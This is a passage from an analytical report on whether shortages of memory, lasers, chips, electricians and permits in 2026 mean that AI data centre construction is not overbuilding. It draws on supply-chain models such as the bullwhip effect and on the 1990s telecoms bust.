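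Ojanperä said Fab 2 was due to start running around the clock by the end of October. Nokia says its San Jose and Pennsylvania sites are meant to meet the demand it expects in 2027 and 2028.

The tenfold increase applies only to testing and packaging. Nokia cannot package more chips than its fabs produce, so total output will grow by much less. The added packaging capacity may simply remove one limit before more wafers start arriving from San Jose and Arizona.

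The Aixtron machines can process 150-millimetre wafers. Aixtron, their German manufacturer, says they also make the layers up to four times more uniform (Semiconductor Today, *Aixtron and Nokia expand collaboration to scale InP photonics for AI infrastructure*). Engineers have to install and adjust each machine before it can make saleable chips, so a machine that arrives in late 2027 will add little before 2028. Semiconductor Today's November article describes the Arizona site as acquired, but Nokia had only signed the purchase agreement in August.

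The Arizona fab opened in 2020 to make radio chips from gallium nitride, and NXP, a Dutch chipmaker, had planned to close it in 2027. Nokia gets a working building and experienced staff, but it has to convert the production lines to another material. Converting a fab is still much quicker than building one. Nokia announced the deal in the summer of 2026 and expects to have space there in early 2027, while Micron's new memory fab in Idaho will have taken nearly five years from groundbreaking to its first wafers. Optical companies can expand sooner than memory makers if they can find suitable fabs and enough indium phosphide wafers.

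### How large the shortage is across the industry

The best-known estimate comes from Lumentum, an American maker of lasers and transceivers. Its chief executive, Michael Hurlston, told analysts in February 2026 that the company was "undershipping customer demand by somewhere around 30%", according to *the indium phosphide squeeze*, by the newsletter writer abhayterminal. At the end of July, *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material* (James, 2026) again put the shortfall at 30%.

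If the figure means that supply is 30% below demand, customers need 43% more than they get (1 ÷ 0.7). But TechInsights' *AI Datacenter Networking Vendor Spotlight* (2026) puts demand in 2025 at roughly 30% above Lumentum's capacity, which would mean customers needed about 30% more. Either way, Lumentum's customers are asking for far less than twice what they receive.

Hotard could still be right, because customers order lasers for the data centres they think they can finish. If memory and power were plentiful, they would plan more data centres and order more lasers, and the shortfall would grow. The 30% figure is the laser shortfall at a pace of building that other shortages may already have slowed.

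Abhayterminal also repeats an estimate that the world needs about 2 million indium phosphide devices a year but can make only 600,000. These figures can hardly be counts of individual chips, since the industry ships many millions of transceivers a year and each can contain several chips.

Lumentum has grown fast despite the shortage. In the quarter to June its revenue rose by 109% from a year earlier to $1,006 million, according to Semiconductor Today's *Lumentum’s quarterly revenue more than doubles year-on-year to over $1bn*. In the next quarter it rose by another 25% to $1.26 billion, with an adjusted gross margin of 53.2%, according to 金融界's *Lumentum第一财季营收12.60亿美元超预期净利4.611亿美元* (2026). The margin had been 50.4% a quarter earlier, so higher prices or more profitable products may explain some of the growth. But Lumentum doubled its sales and still fell about 30% short of demand, so its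 customers' demand must also have roughly doubled.

Coherent, Lumentum's main American rival, has had the same problem. Its chief executive, Jim Anderson, said a shortage of indium phosphide lasers had limited its data centre growth in one quarter, according to abhayterminal.

Nvidia invested $2 billion in each of the two companies in March 2026. Together they hold most of the world's indium phosphide capacity, James reports. Nvidia also promised to buy several billion dollars' worth of Lumentum's products, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lumentum CEO* (2026). The money helps them build capacity, but the purchase commitment reserves some of Lumentum's output for Nvidia, so other buyers may find lasers harder to get until the new capacity opens. Nokia is less exposed than most buyers because it makes its own optical chips, though it needs the same wafers.

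### Is the shortage easing?

The shortage of optical components showed little sign of easing by the end of 2026. By March, Lumentum had sold all it could make through 2027, and in October its chief executive, Hurlston, told Bloomberg that it had sold out through 2029 (Holloway, 2026, *Lumentum Shares Jump as CEO Says Orders Sold Out to 2029*). In late November, the headline of *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom* (Uko, 2026) still described supply as "tightly constrained".

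Lumentum is also short of pump lasers for the amplifiers on long routes. It shipped over 80% more than a year earlier, but Hurlston told investors in August that customers would take everything it could make for the foreseeable future, according to 鲍, in *Lumentum电话会*. Many pump lasers use gallium arsenide, so more indium phosphide would not by itself end the shortage of equipment for links between data centres.

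New products will add to demand while the new fabs are starting up. Lumentum expects orders for the very powerful lasers used in co-packaged optics, where the optical parts sit right beside the switch chip, to rise sharply in the second half of 2027, with large-scale use from 2028. Aixtron cites analysts who expect sales of lasers for AI infrastructure to grow by about 63% a year, from $2.3 billion in 2025 to $43.5 billion in 2031. As an equipment maker, Aixtron has an interest in high forecasts, but even at this rate the market would double about every 17 months, not every year.

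Political decisions could change supply faster than new factories could. American and Chinese negotiators discussed China's export licences for indium phosphide before their presidents met in May 2026, according to Euronext's *China's control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout*. Faster licensing would quickly help laser makers that have spare capacity but too few wafers. It would help Lumentum less if its production lines are already full.

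SemiAnalysis analyst Konrad Wang told the same outlet that indium phosphide was one of several bottlenecks "collectively gating" the construction of AI data centres. The Next Web's *China tightens indium phosphide checks as AI demand climbs* also argues that a shortage slows whole data centres, because transceivers connect thousands of processors. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it is for electricity shortages. In Santa Clara, finished buildings stood empty for lack of power, whereas Lumentum and Coherent describe sales they could not make. A developer short of transceivers can open part of a cluster, or run it with fewer links and accept slower training, so an optical shortage may reduce how much work a data centre does without delaying its opening.

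## What would run short next?

Processors would probably run short next. Nvidia and its main manufacturer both say they cannot meet demand, and most of the chip factories that could make up the shortfall open in 2027 and 2028. If memory, electricity and optical parts became plentiful, builders could speed up only until they had used all the available processors. Local opposition and shortages of electricians would also slow them, more in some places than others.

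### Making the chips

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the most advanced AI processors, which other companies design. Its machines use ultraviolet light to project circuit patterns onto wafers. TSMC labels each generation of its manufacturing process in nanometres, and a lower number means a newer process that fits more circuitry into the same area. Nvidia says its newest system, Vera Rubin, uses chips made with the 3nm and 5nm processes.

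In October 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the gap between supply and demand was still large. Customers were raising their orders while TSMC expanded, so he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). According to VectorShift's summary of a call a year earlier, TSMC had described its capacity for AI chips as very tight and hoped to narrow the gap in 2026.

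TSMC plans to spend $60 to 64 billion in 2026, and considerably more over 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years. It has nearly 20 factories under construction. Wallstreetcn's transcript of the October call gives dates for its new 3nm fabs:

| New 3nm fab | Planned start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Third quarter of 2027 |
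| Tainan, a further fab | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | 2028 |

TSMC does not usually add capacity for a process once it has reached its target, so the new 3nm fabs are a sign of unusual demand. The company is also converting 5nm equipment to 3nm. It expects its 2nm capacity to more than double in 2027, but phone makers also want those chips, and Vera Rubin does not use them. More money would not help much in the short run, because chipmaking machines are also in short supply and, as Wei told analysts in January 2026, a new fab takes two to three years to build.

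AI companies got more memory by outbidding phone makers, but they have less to gain that way at TSMC. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and smartphones brought in 21%. If revenue is a fair guide to capacity and phone makers gave up every wafer, output for high-performance computing would rise by about 31% (21 ÷ 68). AI companies could gain somewhat more by also displacing the PC processors in that category, but the increase would still fall far short of doubling.

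### Packaging them with memory

Packaging has limited the output of AI chips before. In TSMC's CoWoS method, machines place the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of fine wiring. The assembly then goes onto a substrate, a small, dense circuit board that connects it to the rest of the server.

Packages are getting bigger, which uses up packaging capacity. A lithography machine can expose about 858 square millimetres at once, known as the reticle limit. TSMC already mass-produces packages five times that size and is developing others of nine and 14 times. A round 300-millimetre wafer holds about twelve square packages of the five-reticle size, for 60 reticles of useful area, but only about five of the nine-reticle size, for 45. A packaging plant that switched to the larger size would need a third more wafers to package the same area of silicon. TSMC is also working on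 rectangular panels, which waste less space at the edges.

Packaging is easier to expand than chipmaking because more companies can do it. Nvidia announced in November 2026 that Amkor and SPIL, two packaging specialists, were adding capacity for its processors. Kinsus, a Taiwanese company, will increase its substrate capacity for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the present level. Production should start in the second half of 2027, but Kinsus aims to have all the new capacity only in the third quarter of 2028, nearly two years after the announcement.

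### What Nvidia has ordered and expects to sell

Nvidia has been reserving parts years ahead. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July, mainly because of orders for memory, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. They had reached $390 billion by the end of October (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). In August Nvidia forecast that its revenue would grow by 70% in its next financial year (February 2027 to January 2028). Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said that demand was "much greater than 70%" and that the forecast was based on what Nvidia could supply, according to Fortune (2026). Nvidia raised the forecast to about 75% in November, partly because its suppliers could deliver more.

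If Nvidia's sales grew 75% a year, they would double in about 15 months. If Hotard meant that the industry could soon build twice as much as it does now, Nvidia's planned growth would nearly be enough. If he meant twice what the industry would otherwise build in 2027, Nvidia would have to sell 3.5 times as much as this year (2 × 1.75), and TSMC's new fabs open too late for that.

Nvidia's plans for a campus in Ohio allow a rough conversion of its sales to gigawatts. Nvidia expects each generation of its equipment there to bring in $150 to 200 billion. If that refers to the campus's first 4.25 GW, Nvidia earns $35 to 47 billion per gigawatt. Its data centre sales were $107.6 billion in the latest quarter, which at that pace is enough equipment for 9 to 12 GW a year. Its forecast for next year is enough for 15 to 20 GW, and doubling the forecast would mean processors for 30 to 40 GW from Nvidia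 alone. These estimates could be off because today's equipment may cost less per gigawatt than the Ohio campus's will, and Nvidia is reconsidering its prices as its costs rise.

Rising processor rents also point to a shortage, though not necessarily of chips. According to Eastmoney's transcript of Nvidia's November call, some customers are renewing contracts for Nvidia's older Hopper processors at up to twice the original price, and rents for the newer B300 have risen by more than 60% since its launch. These customers rent processors in working data centres, so rents would rise just as much if chips were plentiful but powered buildings were scarce.

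### Electricians and other trades

American contractors were short of workers before the AI boom reached its present size. Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade association, estimated that the US construction industry needed to attract 439,000 extra workers in 2025 and 349,000 in 2026. These figures are forecasts based on the past relationship between construction spending and employment, not counts of vacancies. In a 2025 survey by the Associated General Contractors of America, 92% of firms that were hiring had trouble finding people, and 45% said labour shortages had delayed projects.

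A large site needs thousands of construction workers at its peak. Meta expected more than 5,000 at its Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, a rural district of about 20,000 people. More than 6,000 were working at the Stargate site in Abilene in the autumn of 2025.

If building each gigawatt takes 3,000 workers on average, fewer than at the peak of construction, the 66 GW that JLL counted under construction in North America employ about 200,000 people. Doubling that capacity would take another 200,000, about 2.5% of the roughly 8 million people in American construction, so the industry could probably find them by paying more and drawing crews away from offices and housing.

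Electricians would be harder to find. The United States had about 819,000 of them in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If a third of the extra workers had to be electricians, data centres would need another 66,000, or 8% of the national total. The bureau expects about 81,000 openings for electricians a year, but most of these will come from people retiring or changing jobs. An apprenticeship takes four to five years.

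A crash programme to expand the supply of memory and electricity would take electricians from data centres, because memory fabs, power stations and substations need them too. Prefabrication helps ease the shortage of electricians, since a factory can wire a whole power module before delivery, and one team can work in the same place all year.

### Permits and local opposition

Local opposition is blocking or delaying many data centres. Data Center Watch, a project of the security company 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, and $98 billion in the following three months. The news site Heatmap found at least 25 projects that developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024. Permits also held up Oracle's campus in New Mexico in 2026.

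Dollar totals overstate the effect because they include projects that might never have found financing. A delayed project may still open, and a company that one town turns away can build in another. The cancelled projects Heatmap counted would have used at least 4.7 GW, about 7% of the capacity JLL found under construction in mid-2026. That loss is noticeable, but it can explain little of why the industry isn't building twice as much.

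The dispute over Project Blue, near Tucson, Arizona, shows what opponents of a data centre can change. In June 2025 Pima County's supervisors voted 3 to 2 to sell 290 acres of desert to the developer Beale Infrastructure. Local reporters identified Amazon's cloud division as the intended user, but officials had signed confidentiality agreements and would not name it. Beale wanted city water, so it needed Tucson to annex the land.

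Residents who packed the public meetings argued that a desert city in a long drought should not take on such a large new water user, and they feared that the utility would burn more gas and raise their bills. They also objected that they could not judge a project without knowing whose it was. Beale offered to pay for a pipeline so that the campus could switch from drinking water to treated wastewater, and promised jobs and tax revenue. The city council voted unanimously against annexation in August 2025.

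Beale then redesigned the campus to use air cooling, which needs far less water, and pursued it on county land without the city. The opponents had won a cut in planned water use and delayed Beale by months, but the state's utility regulator approved the campus's electricity contract in December 2025.

Objectors elsewhere often complain about noise from fans and generators, the loss of farmland, or tax breaks for buildings that employ few people once they open. Many of these harms are real and fall on local people, while most of the benefits go to users and shareholders far away. Developers can offer quieter equipment or pay for their own power lines, but this raises their costs and does not guarantee a vote in their favour.

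### China has power but too few chips

China is short of good processors. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has abundant energy, having added more than 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024, mostly solar and wind, compared with about 50 GW in the United States. But Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips do less computing per watt.

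American export rules keep Nvidia's best processors and high-bandwidth memory out of China. Chinese fabs cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses for its most advanced chips. In the quarter to July 2026, shipments of Hopper processors to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data centre revenue, and Nvidia assumed no sales of data centre processors there in its forecast for the next quarter.

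Cheap power lets Chinese companies run less efficient chips, but it cannot make up for having too few chips. A Chinese builder with twice as much electricity could install hardly any more computing power, whereas an American company with processors in storage could use the extra electricity at once. Hotard's claim that shortages of memory and energy slow data centre construction therefore applies mainly to the United States and to Europe, where American companies do much of the building.

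### Which shortage executives think is worst

Executives at the largest companies have named different constraints. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on a podcast in November 2025 that his problem was a lack of powered buildings, and that he might have chips in storage he could not plug in. Two months later Wei told analysts that he had asked cloud companies about electricity, and they had replied that they had arranged it years before and that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck. When an analyst asked Huang in November 2025 to choose between power, financing, memory and chipmaking, he said all of them were constraints, according to VectorShift's summary.

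The companies disagree partly because they face different shortages. Cloud companies with power already arranged are likely to press TSMC for more chips, while Microsoft had evidently bought chips faster than it could house them. The companies also have reasons to emphasise particular shortages. Investors worry less that TSMC is building too many fabs when its customers are desperate for chips. Nadella's account suggested that Microsoft was short of buildings rather than customers.

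The companies' actions are more informative. TSMC sent its own staff to check on construction and power supply at American data centres, and in October 2026 it reported good results. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that cloud companies put their first Vera Rubin systems to work in about a month, half the time the previous generation took. Both facts suggest that the largest buyers have buildings ready.

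Processors are probably the next limit for the hyperscalers, but it seems many smaller companies would still be waiting for a building. In August, Nvidia called securing land, power and buildings "the next critical phase" and agreed to guarantee leases for customers whose credit was too weak. In November it told analysts that it gives priority to customers whose sites and money are ready, which suggests that it does not have enough chips for everyone and that some customers have nowhere to put them.

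Supply of the main inputs in late 2026 stood as follows:

| Input | State of supply | Time needed to add capacity | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Customers have committed to over 75% of Micron's 2027 output | Nearly five years for Micron's Idaho fab | Micron |
| Electricity | Average American wait for a grid connection was four years in mid-2025 | Five to 15 years for new grid infrastructure | JLL, Mercer |
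| Optical parts | Lumentum has sold out through 2029 | About two years in a converted fab | Lumentum, Nokia |
| Advanced logic chips | Large gap between supply and demand | Two to three years for a new fab | TSMC |
| Packaging and substrates | Tight in 2025, now expanding | Nearly two years for Kinsus's substrates | Epoch AI, Nvidia |
| Construction workers | US industry needed 349,000 more in 2026 | Four to five years to train an electrician | Associated Builders and Contractors |
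| Permits and local consent | At least 25 American projects cancelled in 2025 | Months to years, with no certain result | Heatmap |

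## Do shortages show that the industry is not overbuilding?

No. Companies can want more data centres than they can get and still be building too many, because overbuilding depends on what users will pay for the capacity once it opens. Hotard's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Customers would buy more capacity if suppliers could deliver it.
2. Companies that want more than they can get cannot be building too much.
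3. The present pace is therefore not overbuilding.

The first premise has good support, but the second is false as a general rule. It becomes more plausible if we assume that builders have good information about demand. Cloud companies can see how heavily customers use their existing processors and how many customers they turn away. They are also spending largely their own money, at prices that have risen steeply, and would be unlikely to do so unless they expected to earn it back. Their eagerness to build would then be evidence of paying demand that outsiders cannot see directly.

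Several facts fit this version. *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that server makers have raised prices by up to 45% months after signing contracts, and that financial firms building data centres still pay. Rents for Nvidia's processors are rising, even for the old Hopper generation. CBRE found that only 1.6% of data centre space in the main North American markets was vacant in the first half of 2025, a record low. SK Hynix said in October 2026 that requests for its high-bandwidth memory were more than twice what it could supply, according to The Korea Daily's *memory semiconductor LTA* (2026). This is the closest there is to a published figure behind Hotard's "2x", though it covers only one company's sales of one component.

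### Builders are not the final customers

Memory makers sell to the companies that make processors and servers, which sell to cloud companies, which rent computing to AI developers, which sell to businesses and the public. Each seller in this chain bases its own purchases on a forecast of what others will buy. A cloud company may sincerely want twice as much hardware and still overestimate how much computing its customers will buy.

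A builder may also choose to risk having too much. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in July 2024 that for his company the risk of investing too little in AI was far greater than the risk of investing too much. Economists describe this kind of choice with the "newsvendor" rule, named after a seller who has to buy newspapers in the morning without knowing how many people will want one. If each unit of unmet demand costs the buyer $p$ and each unsold unit costs $h$, the best order $z$ satisfies

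$$\Phi(z) = \frac{p}{p+h}$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that demand turns out to be no higher than $z$. Suppose a cloud company thinks that missing a unit of demand would cost it four times as much as owning an idle unit. It should then order enough to cover demand in 80% of cases. If demand could be anything from 50 to 150 units with equal probability, it should order 130, although it expects to need only 100. On average, 32 of the 130 units will be idle. The company has done nothing foolish, and if a supplier could deliver only 90 units, it would truthfully complain of a shortage.

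Competition can make the excess larger. If three companies each build enough to serve 50% of a market, together they have built for 150% of it, even if each plan looks reasonable alone.

Suppliers sometimes also help pay for the orders they receive. Nvidia has invested in companies that buy its processors, a practice that IEEE ComSoc's *Will Nvidia's Retreat from Circular Financing Deals Curtail the AI CAPEX Infrastructure* calls circular financing. In South Korea, people in the industry have discussed whether memory makers should also support their AI customers financially. Hsiao (2026) points out in *South Korean chipmakers face financing dilemma behind AI memory demand* that this would protect future orders but expose the memory makers to their customers' investment risks. An order the seller helps pay for is weaker evidence of demand than one the buyer pays for alone.

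### How shortages inflate orders

Buyers who expect a shortage have a reason to order more than they need. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) explains this incentive as part of its account of the "bullwhip effect", in which orders swing more than sales and the swings grow at each step from the shop to the factory. The paper notes that people already described the DRAM market as far more volatile than the computer market.

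Lee and colleagues modelled rationing with several identical buyers who place orders with one manufacturer before anyone knows how much it will produce. If the orders add up to more than its output, the manufacturer shares out what it has in proportion to the orders. With output $\mu$ and total orders $Q$, a buyer who ordered $z_i$ receives $z_i\mu/Q$. They proved that rational buyers will each order more than they would if supply were unlimited.

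For example, suppose that two buyers, A and B, each need 100 units and the supplier has 120:

| Orders from A and B | Total orders | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 200 | 60 | 60 |
| 200 and 100 | 300 | 80 | 40 |
| 200 and 200 | 400 | 60 | 60 |

Suppose a supplier can make 120 units and divides them in proportion to orders between two buyers, A and B, who each need 100. If both order 100, each gets 60. If A orders 200, it gets 80 and B gets only 40, so B has to inflate its order as well. When both order 200, each gets 60 again, but the supplier now has orders for 400 units. That is more than three times its output, while the buyers need only 1.67 times its output.

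The supplier then expands to 200 units. Each buyer receives the 100 it needs and cancels the rest, so half the orders disappear even though demand has not fallen. If the supplier had expanded to 400 units, half of its capacity would be unused.

In this example, the buyers could each order 1,000 units, because they know that supply is 120 and they can cancel for free. In the model, they hold back because the manufacturer might produce enough to fill every order and leave them with goods they don't need. Lee and colleagues concluded that orders placed under rationing have "little or even negative informational value" for a manufacturer planning its capacity. Real companies have made the mistake of relying on such orders. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect*, a later paper, cites a 1995 Business Week article on why Motorola raised production "way past demand".

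The shortage in the example is real, since both buyers get 40 units fewer than they need, but rationing hides its size. SK Hynix's figure has the same problem, because a company that needs high-bandwidth memory can ask SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for overlapping amounts. Duplication is probably smaller than in the example, since few companies design AI processors and the memory makers work closely with them. Still, nobody outside those companies can tell how much of the excess is real.

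### Capacity arrives after the shortage

Long delivery times make orders swing even when no buyer is trying to get ahead of the others. Someone who sees demand rise will expect some of the rise to last, and has to order enough to cover the whole period until delivery. In another of Lee and colleagues' models, a buyer facing demand $D_t$ this period and $D_{t-1}$ in the period before orders

$$z = D_t + \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho^{\nu+1})}{1-\rho}\,(D_t - D_{t-1})$$

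Here $\rho$ is the share of a change in demand that carries over to the next period, and $\nu$ is the delivery time in periods. In the table below, $\rho = 0.8$, and demand rises from 100 to 110 and then falls to 108.

| Delivery time (periods) | Order when demand is 110 | Order when demand is 108 | Change in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 118 | 106 | −10% |
| 4 | 137 | 103 | −25% |
| 8 | 145 | 101 | −30% |

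When delivery takes four periods, a 2% fall in demand reduces orders by a quarter. AI hardware takes a long time to deliver, so orders could fall sharply even if AI use fell only slightly or stopped growing.

AI processors have already gone through one such swing. *The AI Bullwhip* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that rents for Nvidia's H100 passed $9 an hour in early 2023, when buyers were rushing to get processors. By autumn 2024, as deliveries caught up, online marketplaces offered H100s for about $2 an hour. AI use grew throughout this period, and rents later rose again. A company that had judged its needs by the 2023 shortage would have been right about long-run demand but earned far less than planned in 2024.

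Capacity ordered now will arrive even later. JLL's figures show tenants signing contracts for buildings due in 2028, and Samsung says its extra investment in 2027 will add little to its 2028 output.

### The telecoms boom of the 1990s

The main precedent is the internet boom of the 1990s, which Hotard himself used as a comparison. Customers then would also have built faster if they could have, even though they were building far too much.

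In the late 1990s, American companies such as WorldCom, Qwest, Level 3 and Global Crossing raised tens of billions of dollars to lay optical fibre, often along the same routes. WorldCom had helped to spread the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.5 times a year, and many of the companies planned for that rate. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T, estimated that traffic was doubling about once a year.

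By 2000, lasers and other optical parts were scarce. JDS Uniphase, which sold them to equipment makers such as Nortel and Lucent, was expanding its factories and still could not fill all its orders. Cisco, the leading maker of internet routers, committed to buying parts months in advance. Some of its customers placed the same order with several suppliers, planning to cancel the other orders once one supplier delivered. In the summer of 2000, an equipment maker could have said that its customers would build twice as fast if they could, and might well have been right.

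Then investors stopped funding the new telephone companies, and orders collapsed:

| Company | Sales at or near the peak | Later sales | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | $6.75 billion (quarter to January 2001) | $4.73 billion (next quarter) | −30% |
| Nortel | $30.3 billion (2000) | $10.6 billion (2002) | −65% |
| Lucent | $28.9 billion (year to September 2000) | $8.5 billion (year to September 2003) | −71% |
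| JDS Uniphase | $3.2 billion (year to June 2001) | $0.7 billion (year to June 2003) | −79% |

In January 2001, Nortel was still forecasting 30% growth for the year. Cisco wrote off about $2.2 billion of inventory in a single quarter, mostly parts it had bought because they were scarce. The fall was steepest at JDS Uniphase, the furthest of the four from internet users, as the bullwhip effect would predict. Inflated orders were only part of the cause, since the telephone companies also had far less money to spend.

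Lucent had also made the boom look healthier by lending to its customers. By late 2000 it had promised them as much as $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees. When borrowers such as the wireless company Winstar went bankrupt, Lucent lost the loans and the future sales.

Two of these companies have successors in the current boom. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and Nokia bought the combined company in 2016. JDS Uniphase split in two in 2015, and its laser business became Lumentum, which now says it has sold out through 2029.

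The Wall Street Journal, citing the research firm TeleGeography, reported in 2002 that only 2.7% of installed fibre was in use. This figure overstates the waste. Digging the trench is the expensive part, so companies laid many more strands than they needed at first, and new equipment let each strand carry much more data. New owners later bought unused fibre cheaply and used much of it.

The owners of AI data centres could not wait as long for demand as the owners of fibre could, because buried fibre lasts for decades, while newer processors can make old ones uneconomic within several years. However, they have little reason to install spare processors in advance, since processors are the most expensive part of a data centre.

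Even a company that survives such a trough can take a long time to recover. Cisco's shares did not pass their March 2000 closing peak until December 2025.

### The chip shortage of 2021

Chip buyers went through a similar cycle more recently. Carmakers cancelled chip orders in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic closed showrooms. By the time car sales recovered, chipmakers had sold their capacity to makers of laptops, phones and games consoles, whose customers were stuck at home. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that the shortage cost carmakers $210 billion in sales in 2021.

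Buyers who had run out of chips worth a few dollars each began to stockpile them. By 2022, people were buying fewer phones and PCs, and device makers used up their stocks instead of ordering more. Micron's sales halved, from $30.8 billion in the year to August 2022 to $15.5 billion the following year. Some carmakers were still short of chips because the older types they needed came from different factories.

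The American chipmaker Microchip tried to prevent inflated orders. From February 2021, it gave priority to customers who committed to at least 12 months of orders that they could not cancel. This did not prevent a surplus, but left it with the customers, many of whom took more chips than they could use and later stopped ordering. Microchip's sales fell from $2.29 billion in the second quarter of 2023 to $1.03 billion in the last quarter of 2024.

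### Contracts, profits and full data centres

People who think this boom is different can point to much firmer contracts. Lee and colleagues recommended several remedies for inflated orders, including a contract that limits how much the buyer can change its order. In one common form, the buyer sends a forecast 18 weeks before delivery, may change it by up to 30% four weeks later and by up to 15% four weeks after that, and must then take what it has ordered. Memory contracts now run for years. They cover up to 70% of capacity, according to Han (2026) in *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*. Samsung has signed with ten customers and is negotiating with ten more.

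These contracts are strong evidence that buyers want the memory, but they leave room for prices to fall. *How one chip stock reversed the global tech selloff* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the minimum price in Micron's June contracts would give it a gross margin above its previous record, which was in the low 60s per cent. In the quarter it reported in June, Micron's actual margin was 84.9%, so it was selling memory for about 6.6 times what it cost to make. At a margin of 62%, the price would be about 2.6 times the cost. If costs stayed the same, prices could therefore fall by roughly 60% before they reached the minimum.

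In September, the deposits and guarantees behind Micron's contracts came to about 21% of the contracted sales. If demand collapsed, a desperate customer might give up its deposit and try to renegotiate. Server makers have already raised prices after signing contracts, which shows that a contract may not hold when one side has much more bargaining power, as buyers would in a glut.

Hyperscalers are also much richer than the telephone companies of 2000. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta each make tens of billions of dollars in profit a year from advertising, cloud services and software, so they could survive a bad investment in data centres. Their suppliers would then be less likely than Lucent was to lose money on unpaid bills. But a rich company can also overbuild, and it may carry on for longer because no lender forces it to stop. Shilov (2026) reports in *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2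 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory* that Google alone had committed $811 billion by August.

The best evidence on Hotard's side is that little capacity seems to be idle today, but this mostly reflects decisions that companies made two or more years ago. By JLL's and Epoch AI's figures, North America alone had roughly three times as much capacity under construction in mid-2026 as all the world's AI chips had needed in January. Companies could be building too many data centres even if the existing ones are full. A low vacancy rate also shows only that the space is rented, and tenants may not be using all of it.

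Hotard could better use the same facts to argue that the shortages make overbuilding less likely. If a lack of memory and power limits construction, companies can't build everything they would like to, including projects they would later regret. A shortage of fibre in 1998 might have saved the telephone companies a lot of money. But the shortages don't rule out overbuilding, because even at the slower pace, companies could build more than users will pay for.

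Memory shortages also make a site more expensive to build, so users have to pay more to cover its cost. Suppose a site costs $100 million, of which $30 million is memory. If the price of memory halves by 2028, a competitor can build the same site for $85 million and charge less for computing. The first owner may then fail to recover its costs even if it fills every rack.

### How to tell real orders from inflated ones

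Forss (2026), in *The AI infrastructure paradox*, argues that announced demand is a poor guide to durable investment. Several other kinds of evidence are harder to inflate:

| Evidence | If orders are inflated | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellations | They jump as soon as delivery times shorten | Delivery times for memory and optical parts have hardly shortened yet |
| Customers' stocks | Memory and processors pile up | Few companies publish figures |
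| Deposits | Small or refundable | $32 billion in deposits and guarantees at Micron |
| Rents for working processors | Flat or falling | Rising |

Cancellations would be the clearest test, but they cannot happen until supply improves. In the example with two buyers, the supplier discovers the false orders only after it has expanded. For memory, that test may come around 2028, when TrendForce expects new factories to add significantly to supply. Samsung and SK Hynix are preparing in case demand falls short. Samsung plans to build the factory space first and install machines only as demand requires, and SK Hynix will open its new space in phases, according to The Korea Daily.

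Nvidia gives priority to customers whose sites and money are ready. This should also reduce false orders, because a customer gains little by asking for more. Lee and colleagues suggested a similar remedy, in which the supplier allocates scarce goods by each buyer's past sales. But Nvidia's method only shows that a customer can install the processors. A company with an empty data hall and plenty of money may still have too few paying users.

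Investors seem unsure that full order books will last. Shares in Samsung and SK Hynix have fallen a long way despite record results, and at the end of October Samsung's were 39.9% below their highest price of the past year. Ganglani reports that the Bank of Korea estimated South Korea's exports could be up to $100 billion lower than it had forecast if American technology companies cut their spending on AI infrastructure. That is about a tenth of what the country was on course to export in 2026.

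Processor rental prices are the most useful evidence available now, because nobody can stockpile an hour of computing. A company that fears a shortage may order extra memory and store it, but one that rents a processor for the afternoon probably has work for it. Rising rental prices therefore suggest that much of the demand is real. Long rental contracts are weaker evidence, because a company can reserve processors in case it needs them later. Many renters are also young AI firms spending their investors' money, so even a fully rented data centre may depend on customers who do not yet earn enough to cover the rent.

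## Could AI earn enough to pay for the building?

AI does not yet earn enough to pay for the building, but its revenue is growing fast enough that it might within a few years. The AI data centres running in late 2026 probably cost more to own and operate than AI brings in, and companies plan to build several times as many. Whether revenue from users eventually covers the cost depends mostly on how long the chips stay useful and whether AI companies find large markets beyond the products they sell today.

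In reporting Hotard's interview, Dina contrasted his confidence with two estimates. The consultancy Bain estimated how much AI would have to earn worldwide, and the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School estimated how much the building will cost in the United States.

### Bain's $6 trillion a year

Bain published its figure in September 2026, in Quinn (2026), *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout*. It expects the world to spend $1.5 trillion a year on AI infrastructure by 2031, including upgrades to equipment already installed. It then assumes that capital spending runs at about 25% of the industry's revenue, in line with trends among cloud providers, according to Dina (2026), in *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031 to pay for its data*. If $I$ is yearly investment and $k$ is its share of revenue, the revenue needed is

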